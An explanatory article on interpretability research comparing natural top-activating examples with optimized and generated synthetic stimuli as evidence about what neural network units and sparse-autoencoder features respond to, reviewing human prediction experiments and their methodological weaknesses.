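# Natural examples and synthetic stimuli as evidence about features inside neural networks

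## Two ways to find out what a unit responds to

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a category or a guess at the next word. Each of its layers takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. The resulting list is the input to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting millions or billions of them a little at a time until the outputs on a large dataset are mostly right. Afterwards, even the people who built the network cannot say what most of the numbers in its middle layers stand for.

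One of the oldest methods in interpretability research is to find out what a unit responds to by looking at the inputs that make its activation large. Researchers can search for these inputs in a collection of real photographs or texts. They can also create them, most often by letting an optimization algorithm adjust an image until the activation stops rising. The two approaches often give different answers. For example, the photographs may all show dogs while the optimized image shows a texture that doesn't belong to any animal.

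### Units, features and sparse autoencoders

A *unit* is a quantity measured inside a network that depends on the input, and its *activation* is its value on a given input. In convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, a layer slides a small filter across the picture and records a response at every position. This grid of responses is called a channel, or a feature map in older papers, and researchers often treat its average as the unit. In the transformers behind current language models, the usual unit is a neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a single computational unit in the intermediate layer of an MLP, the part of a transformer that processes each word separately.

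A *feature* is a direction in the network's internal state that researchers think represents some property of the input. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its state is a list of 1,000 activations, and a direction is a set of weights for adding them up. A unit is the direction with one weight set to 1 and the others set to 0.

Researchers turned to directions because many units seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If so, a researcher has to separate the concepts before studying them. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the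 first network's internal state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary, which may hold a hundred thousand entries or several million. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), on Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random SAE features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable.

There is reason to be cautious about SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built artificial data out of 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of SAE on it. Three of the four reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining 67 to 73% of its variance, but recovered almost none of the known features. Several groups have also argued again for studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do. Cammarata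 estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that most tools still rely on learned features and directions. This disagreement matters little for the choice of evidence, because somebody has to find out which inputs activate a unit whether it is a neuron or an SAE feature.

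### Ranking real inputs

The older procedure needs only a network, a unit and a dataset, preferably one not used in training. A researcher runs every input through the network, records the unit's activation on each and looks at the inputs with the highest activations. For images, researchers customarily show the top nine. Each is a *natural exemplar*, a real input that activates the unit strongly, also called a top-activating or maximally activating dataset example. The researcher then tries to describe what these inputs have in common.

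Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the procedure as a formula:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \; \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of images held back from training, $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in a layer, and $v$ is the direction under study. The top images for a randomly chosen direction looked as coherent as those for a single unit, so nine pictures with an obvious common theme are weak evidence that the network uses a direction for anything in particular.

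For language models, the same procedure is a *corpus search*, a scan of a body of text for the passages that activate a feature most. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a typical method. It ranks stored passages by their highest activation, drops duplicates, and keeps up to twelve. For each passage, it shows the token (a word or piece of a word) where activation peaks and up to 18 tokens on either side, and marks every stretch that reaches at least 60% of the peak value.

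Since there can be a million features to label, another language model usually reads these passages. It uses evidence about when a feature activates to write a short description, called an *automated label*. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the common pipeline, in which a model writes a description of about 10 to 20 tokens from documents sampled across the feature's activation range. A model then predicts, from the description alone, where the feature will be active in other text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

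Natural examples are still the starting point for image features too. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) shows a judging model the images that most activate a feature, with the active patches highlighted, and asks which of two other images activates it more. In other conditions it adds the least activating images, or reconstructions of the top images with the feature turned up and down. The judge must pick one of the two options (a *forced-choice task*), so guessing gives 50% correct.

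### Climbing the gradient

*Activation maximization* dispenses with the dataset. It searches for an input that makes a unit's activation as high as possible, usually by gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly.
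4. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat, hundreds or thousands of times, until the activation levels off.

Activation maximization works much like training a network, except that it changes the input instead of the weights.

Left at that, the procedure tends to produce rubbish. The activation climbs very high, and the image is a field of fine-grained noise that looks like nothing to a person. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty $R(x)$ that grows as the image becomes less like a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the method, give the general form, where $a(x)$ is the activation on image $x$:

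$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \; \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

Each step then combines a pull towards higher activation with a pull towards a lower penalty:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The two step sizes $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the balance, and researchers choose them by trial. The image that results is a *feature visualization*.

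The simplest penalties discourage very bright or very dark pixels. Total variation, which is also common, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so smooth images get a smaller penalty than grainy ones. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges, because edges, like grain, are high-frequency detail.

With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step. A noise pattern that depends on exact alignment with the pixel grid loses its effect when it moves, so over many steps the image accumulates patterns that still activate the unit after a small displacement. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rescaled them by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and shifted them again by up to 8 pixels at each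 of 2,560 steps. They also optimized the strengths of the image's wave components instead of its pixels, which slows the build-up of fine noise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use the same combination on newer networks.

A generator, a separate network that turns a short code into a realistic picture, provides a stronger constraint. The search then runs over codes, so it can find only pictures that the generator can produce. These images look far better, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes unclear whether a given detail comes from the unit or from the generator. Later methods for making natural-looking images have had the same problem.

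Olah and colleagues place all of these methods on one scale, according to how strictly they constrain the image. Optimization with no penalty is at one end. Ranking dataset examples is at the other, because it amounts to a constraint so strict that only existing photographs satisfy it.

### Optimized, generated and hand-designed probes

A *synthetic probe* is any input made to test a unit or feature, and optimization is only one way to make it. The activation mainly guides the optimization, and penalties chosen by the researcher restrain it. An optimized probe is often an *off-distribution input*, unlike anything in the network's training data or in ordinary use.

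A generated probe comes from a model trained to produce plausible text or images, so it may look ordinary. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a language model given a short description of a neuron could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) trains a model to write text that activates a chosen direction, without using a description. One test passage was about a telegram and a ration book and didn't mention war, but all eight texts the model wrote for it did.

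Hand-designed probes are the oldest. In the 1950s the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat a variety of images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a particular position and angle. Experimenters usually start with a hypothesis when designing such a probe. They can also remove the part of the stimulus that is supposed to matter and check that the activation falls, which the other two methods seldom test.

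### The original case for each side

Activation maximization began as a response to problems with using natural examples. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) first considered picking the dataset samples that activated a unit most, but they didn't know how many samples to keep, how to combine them, or which part of each sample was responsible for the activation. They decided that they had "needlessly" restricted themselves to the dataset, and instead used optimization to search for an input that maximized the unit's activation, with the overall size of the input, $\lVert x \rVert$, held at the dataset's average.

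Their networks were small, trained on handwritten digits and on patches of photographs 12 pixels square. Nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern, which surprised them, but with patches 20 pixels square the starts no longer agreed. They also deliberately let pixel values go outside the range found in the data, because enforcing the range gave worse pictures on the digits. The method was therefore producing images outside the distribution of real inputs from its first year.

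Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, objected that a single optimum depends on careful initialization and gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes in the input that leave its activation high. They went back to real images and showed the nine that activated each channel most, along with a projection of the activation back into pixels to show which structures in each image were responsible. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, and only the projections made it clear that the channel responded to the grass in the background. They also supported the natural examples with a hand-designed probe, a grey square that they slid across test images, and found that the activation dropped when the square covered the relevant part.

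*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new penalties because earlier optimized images had been hard to recognize. By 2017 the images were clear enough for Olah and colleagues to argue that optimization was the better guide to what a unit responds to, since it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. If every photograph of a bird also has a branch in it, ranking photographs cannot show which of the two the unit responds to, but an optimizer adds only what raises the activation.

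The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a case that combined both kinds of evidence. They optimized images until a captioning network, which describes pictures in words, produced a sentence about a bird sitting on a branch. The images showed branches but no birds. They then used an image editor to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The optimized images suggested that branches alone could make the network mention a bird, and the edited photograph confirmed it. Together, the two results are much stronger evidence than either would have been alone.

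The same survey lists four faults of dataset examples. Testing every unit on a large image set takes a lot of computation. The most informative images may not be in the set, because the space of possible images is vast. It is often unclear which part of an image causes the activation. Many examples are also hard to summarize in a single description. The survey adds that the top nine images may show only one of several kinds of input that activate the unit. Computation has become less of an obstacle, now that researchers search billions of tokens for a neuron's strongest activations. Missing inputs remain more of a concern, since the texts written for Tigges and colleagues scored higher than everything in their corpus.

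One argument for natural examples is that people use networks on natural inputs. For that reason, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested participants' predictions on real photographs in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants answered correctly 92% of the time with natural exemplars and 82% of the time with optimized images. The researchers also questioned whether an optimized image, which depends on penalties people choose, shows what the network responds to or what people find easy to read. They noted that showing only what maximizes activation leaves out whatever produces, say, 70% of the maximum.

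Olah and colleagues acknowledged that dataset examples have a big advantage in diversity and cover the whole range of activations, whereas optimization generally gives one extreme. Diversity mattered for one of their own units. A single optimized image suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads, but several images optimized with an added term that pushed them to differ from one another pointed to fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with fur texture and included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

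Natural examples have a limitation too, which Szegedy and colleagues pointed out in 2013. Ranking images from a dataset gives some insight into how a network behaves on that kind of image, but it does not explain how the network behaves on other possible inputs. In the same paper, they showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a photograph.

### An invented unit

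A made-up example shows how both methods can mislead about the same unit. In this example, three properties of an image, each scored from 0 to 1, determine the unit's activation: how clearly the image shows an eye, how much fur it contains, and how much of it has a certain fine texture.

$$\text{activation} = 1.0 \times \text{eye} + 0.2 \times \text{fur} + 3.0 \times \text{texture}$$

Suppose that no real photograph has a texture value above 0.01.

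A researcher who ranks photographs by the unit's response finds nine dogs at the top. The highest-scoring photograph has a clear eye, a full coat and the most texture a photograph can have, for a score of 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.03 = 1.23, and the other eight are similar. Because eye and fur appear together in all nine, the researcher cannot tell from them that the eye counts five times as much as the fur. "Dog face" and "fur" would both be natural descriptions of the unit. If most of the dogs are standing on grass, the researcher may also suspect the grass, although it has no effect on this unit.

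Gradient ascent never adds grass to the image, because grass has zero weight. This is the strongest support for the argument of Olah and colleagues. But every step also raises the texture three times as fast as the eye and fifteen times as fast as the fur. With all three at their limit, the image scores 4.2, of which 3.0 (71%) comes from a texture that no photograph contains at that strength. A researcher who called this a texture unit would be right about the largest term in the formula but would predict the unit's behaviour on photographs badly, because there the texture can change the activation by at most 0.03 and the eye by up to 1.0.

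A texture penalty helps only partly. With 4.0 × texture subtracted, the best image has a full eye, full fur and no texture, and its activation is 1.2. It now looks like a dog but, like the photographs, doesn't show how the unit's responses to eye and fur differ.

Editing the highest-scoring photograph would settle that difference. Painting out the eye lowers the score from 1.23 to 0.23, while replacing the fur with smooth skin lowers it only to 1.03. Neither edit would lead anyone to the texture, because a person has no reason to try it until an optimizer has produced it.

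## Experiments in which people predict a unit's response

If one kind of evidence explains a unit better than another, people who have studied it should be better at guessing how the unit will respond to an image they haven't seen. Since 2020 researchers have put this to more than two thousand participants. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the quantity of interest explanation utility. It is the accuracy people reach with an explanation minus the accuracy they reach without one:

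$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

The second term is easy to forget. People can pick the right answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation, and the most serious criticism of these experiments is about how often this happened.

### Choosing between two photographs

Earlier studies had asked people to predict only a network's final decision. Borowski and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind on a network's middle layers. They used Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Olah and colleagues had developed their feature visualizations on the same network, so the optimized images came from a method already tuned for it.

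On each trial, a participant saw two photographs, the query images, in the middle of the screen. One activated a certain channel very strongly and the other was near the bottom of the channel's range. Nine reference images on the right also activated the channel strongly, and nine on the left activated it least. To choose the query image that belonged with the images on the right, the participant clicked a number from 1 to 3 that also recorded their confidence. There was no time limit, and the program showed which photograph was correct after every answer.

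Only the reference images changed between conditions. They were either photographs from ImageNet or images that the researchers had optimized to raise or lower the channel's activation, and a control condition had no reference images. The researchers chose query images from the extremes of each channel's activation range because they wanted to know the best that people could do.

The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, who answered questions about 45 channels. The researchers drew 36 of the channels at random and picked the other nine because their visualizations looked easy to interpret. They included photographs only as a baseline for judging the optimized images. Without references, participants did little better than guessing, so their 82% accuracy with optimized images is a utility of roughly 32 points, and their 92% accuracy with photographs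 is a utility of roughly 42. With photographs, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster when they were right, and were much more often highly confident.

A second experiment covered 80 channels and had 23 participants, 13 of whom had no background in the field. The researchers told these lay participants that they were looking for the "favorite images" of a computer program. This explanation was apparently enough, since experts and lay people did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic images. With all 18 reference images, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images, a wider gap than in the first experiment.

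The second experiment also varied how many references people saw, because publications often show only a single optimized image. With one strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones, people were 73% accurate when the reference was a photograph and 64% accurate when it was an optimized image (65% in the paper's abstract). A reader who sees one feature visualization in an article is in roughly the same position, and can expect to predict which of two very different photographs activates the unit more strongly about two times in three.

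Borowski and colleagues found little support for critics' suspicion that published visualizations looked convincing because researchers had chosen the best ones. Accuracy was slightly higher on the nine hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant for photographs or synthetic images when each was analyzed separately. Photographs led to higher accuracy than synthetic images on the hand-picked channels too.

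The averages hide some large differences between channels. For one channel in a late layer, four of the ten participants answered correctly with optimized images and nine did with photographs. For another channel, these numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel are too few to support strong conclusions about any single channel, but the researchers noticed that the reference images in the condition where participants did poorly tended to be diverse, or to share something that doesn't correspond to an ordinary concept. For one channel in an early layer, which seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes, only the photographs showed the stripes clearly.

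Participants' opinions of the optimized images varied even more. They rated how well these images explained a set of photographs on a scale from −100 to +100, and their ratings were spread widely around a neutral average. A few found the optimized images exhausting to look at. Four said that their gut feeling about the images was more reliable than further thought. The researchers admitted that they were often surprised by correct answers and could not see how participants had reached them.

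### Whether the test favours photographs

One objection is that the design favors natural reference images, because they and the query images are both photographs that activate the channel strongly. Borowski and colleagues raised this objection themselves and gave two answers. First, they used photographs as queries because natural inputs are what people mostly want explained. Second, supporters of optimization had argued that an optimized image captures what a unit is sensitive to more precisely because it does not have to look like a photograph. If so, that precision should help people predict the unit's response to photographs, but in this experiment optimized images helped less than nine natural photographs did.

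These answers are useful to someone asking about photographs, but they don't establish that the optimized images misrepresented the channels. If a channel behaved like the invented unit in the previous section, a participant could have learned something true about the texture, but no query image in this experiment could have let them use that knowledge. The optimized references also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so the two conditions differed in more than realism.

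Participants can also choose correctly without knowing what the channel responds to. On the project's web page, Borowski and colleagues explain that the question comes down to which of the two central images is more similar to the ones on the right. If the photographs on the right mostly show dogs on grass, a query image of a dog on grass is the easy choice, whichever part of the scene the channel responds to. Optimized images were supposed to show which part matters, but this task doesn't test whether they do.

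### Predicting what an occlusion does

To address this, the same group designed a second task, described in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They reasoned that a person who knows what causes an activation should be able to predict the effect of interfering with that cause. If a channel responds to dogs' heads, covering the head should lower its activation a lot, while covering the tail should not.

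They began by repeating the earlier experiment online with 260 paid crowd workers, each of whom saw only one kind of reference image. Accuracy was 84% with photographs and 65% with optimized images. The earlier laboratory samples were small (10 or 23 people), and this replication is the best evidence that the original result was not due to who happened to take part.

For the new task they took a photograph that activated a channel as strongly as almost anything in ImageNet and made two copies. On each copy they placed a plain square, 90 pixels on a side, in the average colour of the pixels it covered. A program had tried every possible position. In one copy the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other it was where the activation stayed highest. Participants saw the intact photograph and the two copies and had to say which copy activated the channel more. They did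 this for 18 channels, two from each of nine layers of Inception V1, and each person worked with only one of five kinds of reference:

- *Synthetic*: nine optimized images, made to differ from one another.
- *Natural*: nine photographs that activated the channel strongly.
- *Mixed*: five photographs and four optimized images.
- *Blurred*: the natural photographs with everything blurred except the one patch that mattered most to the channel.
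- *None*: no references at all.

Each condition had fifty workers after the researchers excluded people who failed easy check questions or finished implausibly fast. Workers with no references were right 60% of the time. Those who saw optimized images were right 67% of the time (68% in the abstract), and those given the other three kinds of reference were right between 66% and 67% of the time. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the rest.

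To explain how people who knew nothing about the channel could score 60%, the researchers tested four rules that a person might follow without references. The first picks the copy whose square is further from the centre of the picture. The second picks the copy that leaves more of the main object visible, which three of the researchers judged by eye. The third picks the copy whose square covers the plainer region, such as a patch of sky. The fourth uses a program that predicts where people will look, and picks the copy whose square hides less of that area. The main-object and plain-region rules both scored about 63%. The plain-region rule only measures how varied the covered pixels are, yet it came within four points of people who had studied nine images of what the channel responds to.

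Carelessness among the crowd workers probably doesn't explain the results. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, answered all the questions themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. The workers also took longer when they had references, which suggests that they used them. They agreed with one another slightly more than would be expected by chance. Agreement was rather low among those who had only optimized images, perhaps because people have less practice interpreting them.

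The result counts against the claim that optimized images give people special insight into what causes a unit to respond. The task was well suited to revealing such insight because the two options were copies of the same photograph, so participants couldn't rely on matching the general scene and had to know which part mattered. The advantage of photographs also disappeared, which fits the suspicion that it had come largely from general resemblance.

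The task may be too blunt to separate a good explanation from a mediocre one. The blurred photographs practically showed people which patch mattered, yet those people did no better than anyone else. The square covers 16% of the picture, so it often hides an animal's whole head and cannot separate the effect of an eye from that of the fur around it. In many trials the two squares also had fairly similar effects on the activation, and accuracy was higher when the effects differed more. With margins of error of 3 to 5 points, the experiment rules out a large causal advantage for optimized images on these 18 channels, but not a small one. Zimmermann and colleagues noted that a fixed-size square limits how precisely an intervention can target the relevant part, and suggested that later work try subtler edits.

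A photograph with a grey-brown square on it is not quite a natural image, so the network might have responded to it strangely. This concern turned out to be minor. The researchers compared the network's five most likely categories before and after covering part of the picture, and they overlapped in 97.8% of cases.

### Nine networks and harder questions

Both experiments used a single network from the mid-2010s. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the choice between two photographs to nine networks, mainly to test whether larger or better-trained networks have units that are easier to understand. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included two vision transformers, two networks trained with CLIP (a method that learns from hundreds of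 millions of captioned images), and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them.

More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. About 76,000 of these passed every quality check. The researchers released all the responses as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability. About 30 people judged each unit in each condition.

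With natural exemplars, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Accuracy was slightly lower for the newest designs.

The usual settings for feature visualization suit GoogLeNet but can work badly elsewhere, sometimes even for two units in the same layer. To rule out poor settings as an explanation for the results, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a procedure that ran the optimization for at least 2,500 steps, stopped when progress levelled off, and then searched for the most diverse set of images that still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. They could not get satisfactory images for the two vision transformers, so they left those networks out of this condition. In all seven remaining networks, people did better with photographs than with optimized images.

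The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a particularly good test of optimized images because it should produce cleaner ones. Gradient ascent on an ordinary network tends to drift into the same kind of noise-like patterns that fool the network, and adversarial training makes a network more resistant to them. The images did seem cleaner, since people predicted this network's units from them significantly better than they predicted the ordinary ResNet-50's units from its optimized images. People still did far better with photographs. Optimized images also seemed to help less with networks that classified more accurately, but photographs showed no such trend.

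Participants who saw photographs were usually more likely to be right when they said they were sure. With optimized images, this was true for at most two of the seven networks, so participants usually could not tell when the images had helped them.

All of these results come from the easiest version of the task, in which one query image is among the strongest activators in ImageNet and the other is among the weakest. The researchers repeated the experiment on two networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained with CLIP, using less extreme query images but the same references. In the mildest version, the strong query image came from the 99th percentile, so only 1% of the roughly 1.28 million training images, or nearly 13,000, activated the unit more.

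Accuracy with optimized images fell close to 50%, and the researchers didn't test them in a harder version of the task. Accuracy with photographs also dropped steeply at the 99th percentile, and fell further at the 95th and 85th. People did not reliably understand the same units in the hard version that they had understood well in the easy version.

One could object that this is unfair when a unit responds to two different things. If a unit responds most strongly to cat faces and slightly less to car fronts, references showing cats cannot prepare anyone for a question about cars. The researchers examined the distribution of activations for a sample of units and found a single hump that tapered off smoothly. They took this as a sign that the harder query images belonged to the same kind of behaviour as the references. This is only weak evidence, because two overlapping kinds of input can easily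 produce a single smooth hump.

Either way, the drop means that the 80% and 90% scores show only that people can recognize another image from one extreme of a unit's responses when the alternative comes from the opposite extreme. People learn much less about how the unit responds to an ordinary picture from nine top-ranked photographs, and almost nothing from nine optimized images.

### A similarity score in place of participants

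The nine-network study cost about 12,000 US dollars and covered a tiny fraction of the units in those networks, so its authors hoped that somebody would automate the test. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) made an early attempt, using LPIPS, a standard measure of how alike two images look, to predict which units people would find interpretable. The predictions matched human judgments moderately well in the first two of four groups of layers in a ResNet-50, scoring up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

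In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant altogether. Their method uses DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgments of how similar two images are. Write $f(q, e)$ for the similarity between a query image $q$ and a reference $e$, and $s(q, E)$ for the average similarity between $q$ and a whole set of references $E$. For the strongly activating query $q^+$, the program calculates how much closer it is to the strongly activating references $E^+$ than to the weakly activating ones $E^-$, and then does the same for the other query $q^-$:

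$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)$$

The probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant the researchers fitted on 5% of the units in the earlier dataset. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 different trials.

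Averaged by network, these scores correlated with the human results at 0.98. For individual units the correlation was 0.80. Human scores based on 30 answers are noisy, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82. They then tested their predictions on new units, picking the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks. As predicted, the 236 people they recruited did best on the units with the highest scores and worst on those with the lowest.

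The automated test made much larger comparisons possible. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tend to have less interpretable units. A summary of the work, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), estimates that testing people instead would have cost about a billion dollars. Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one network through training. Its units' average interpretability score jumped during the first pass through the data, then declined steadily while accuracy kept improving.

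The score's success suggests that people may learn less from exemplars than one might hope. DreamSim only compares pictures with each other and has no access to the unit, yet its scores predict almost all of the reliable variation in how well people do from one unit to the next. People may be doing something cleverer that gives the same results, since photographs that share a nameable property usually look alike too, but nothing in the data requires that explanation. The main analyses also used only photographs as references, because people had done best with them, so the score carries over any bias the original task had.

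### Answering by elimination

Another weakness of the task is that participants can solve it by elimination. After the first experiment, a few of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they often did this. If one query image obviously belonged with the weakly activating references on the left, they chose the other, without needing to know what the strongly activating references on the right had in common.

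In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can do with this strategy. In trials from the nine-network study, they kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Such photographs contain almost no information about what activates the unit. If the task measured only whether people understood the unit, their accuracy should have dropped to 50%.

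For a ResNet-50, 62 participants answered 60.0% of 2,480 trials correctly (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For the vision transformer ViT-B/32, 46 participants answered 53.6% of 1,840 trials correctly (95% confidence interval 51.3% to 55.9%). In one illustrated example, the weakly activating reference images show corn. A participant can infer that the unit does not detect corn and reject the query image containing it, without knowing what the unit does respond to.

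The size of the shortcut differs between networks, so Colin and colleagues argue that raw scores cannot be used to rank them. In the nine-network study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. The order reverses when each network is compared with its own baseline, because ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 scored 26 or 27 points above its baseline.

That reversal depends on subtracting the baseline, which is not the only reasonable correction. Suppose that people truly recognize the feature on a share $k$ of the trials and fall back on elimination, with success rate $b$, on the others. Their accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)\,b$, which gives

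$$k = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

The value of $k$ is nearly the same for the ResNet (57.5%) and the transformer (56.9%). The warning about raw scores still holds, but these numbers do not support the claim that the transformer is more interpretable.

Some of the advantage of natural exemplars over optimized images could come from making the wrong answer easier to rule out. The control experiment used only photographs as references, and nobody has measured how often people can eliminate the wrong answer when the weakly activating references are optimized images. They may do so less often, because the wrong query image is itself a photograph that activates the unit weakly, and it is more likely to resemble nine other such photographs than nine optimized images.

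We can roughly estimate how much by making an unfavourable assumption, that elimination succeeds 60% of the time with photographs, as it did for the ResNet-50, and doesn't help with optimized images, so their baseline is 50%. Under this assumption, the three experiments on Inception V1 that used both strongly and weakly activating references come out as follows, with photographs first in each pair.

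| Experiment | Accuracy | Points above baseline | Share recognized ($k$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment, 10 people | 92% / 82% | 32 / 32 | 80% / 64% |
| Second laboratory experiment, 23 people | 91% / 72% | 31 / 22 | 78% / 44% |
| Online replication, 260 people | 84% / 65% | 24 / 15 | 60% / 30% |

Simple subtraction eliminates the ten-point lead that photographs have in the first and best-known experiment. Photographs still lead by nine points in the two later ones, and with the other correction they lead in every experiment. The 60% figure comes from a different network, so it could be too low for Inception V1. It could also be too low because the middle-ranked photographs, which participants had good reason to take seriously, may have misled some of them.

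Better evidence comes from trials without weakly activating references, which participants could otherwise use to rule out answers. Borowski and colleagues included such trials in their second experiment because of what their participants had told them. Participants still scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images, by 73% to 64% with one reference, and again with nine. So elimination certainly inflated the absolute scores and may have widened the gap, but it did not create the gap. Removing the weakly activating references does not address the other problem, that reference photographs resemble the test images simply because both are photographs.

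Researchers still use versions of the matching task. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), which compares differently trained networks, participants see a cluster of 24 images from the top or bottom of a channel's range and choose which of two other clusters better matches it. They don't see a separate set of counterexamples beside the target, which makes it harder to work backwards, but they can still find the answer from general resemblance alone.

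### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues proposed replacing the choice between two images with two other tasks. Both use sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers instead of single units. For each feature, the participant sees nine photographs that activate it strongly, heatmaps showing where the feature is active in each photograph, and an optimized image.

In the first task, the participant looks at a new photograph and clicks on the place where they expect the feature to be active. A program compares the click with a heatmap for that photograph, which another program has made by hiding random parts of the picture and recording the effect. Some features are active in one small spot and others over half the picture, so the researchers rescaled the result. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower or equal heatmap value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same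 quantity for the heatmap's average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If 80% of the pixels have values below the average, a click on a pixel with a higher value than 90% of the others scores 0.75, and a click on one with a higher value than 40% of the others scores 0.25.

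The researchers describe 0.5 as chance, which is a little misleading because 0.5 is the score for clicking on a spot of average activation. Random clicks on the heatmap in this example would average 0.35, because most of the picture is below average. Random clicks therefore score lower on features confined to a small area than on spread-out ones. The networks with the most localized features still scored highest, so this effect doesn't explain why other networks did badly.

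In the second task, participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers use a CLIP model, which can compare text with images, to score how well each description fits small crops from the parts of the nine photographs where the feature is most active. They also measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. High similarity suggests that the evidence leads people to the same interpretation, although they could all be making the same mistake.

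In neither task can participants reach an answer by ruling out a wrong option. After excluding people who failed the checks, the researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. A conventional vision transformer trained on labelled images, ViT-B, had a median score of 86 out of 100 for pointing. Four newer general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80, and also did worse than ViT-B on both measures of description. The six models ranked in much the same order on both tasks.

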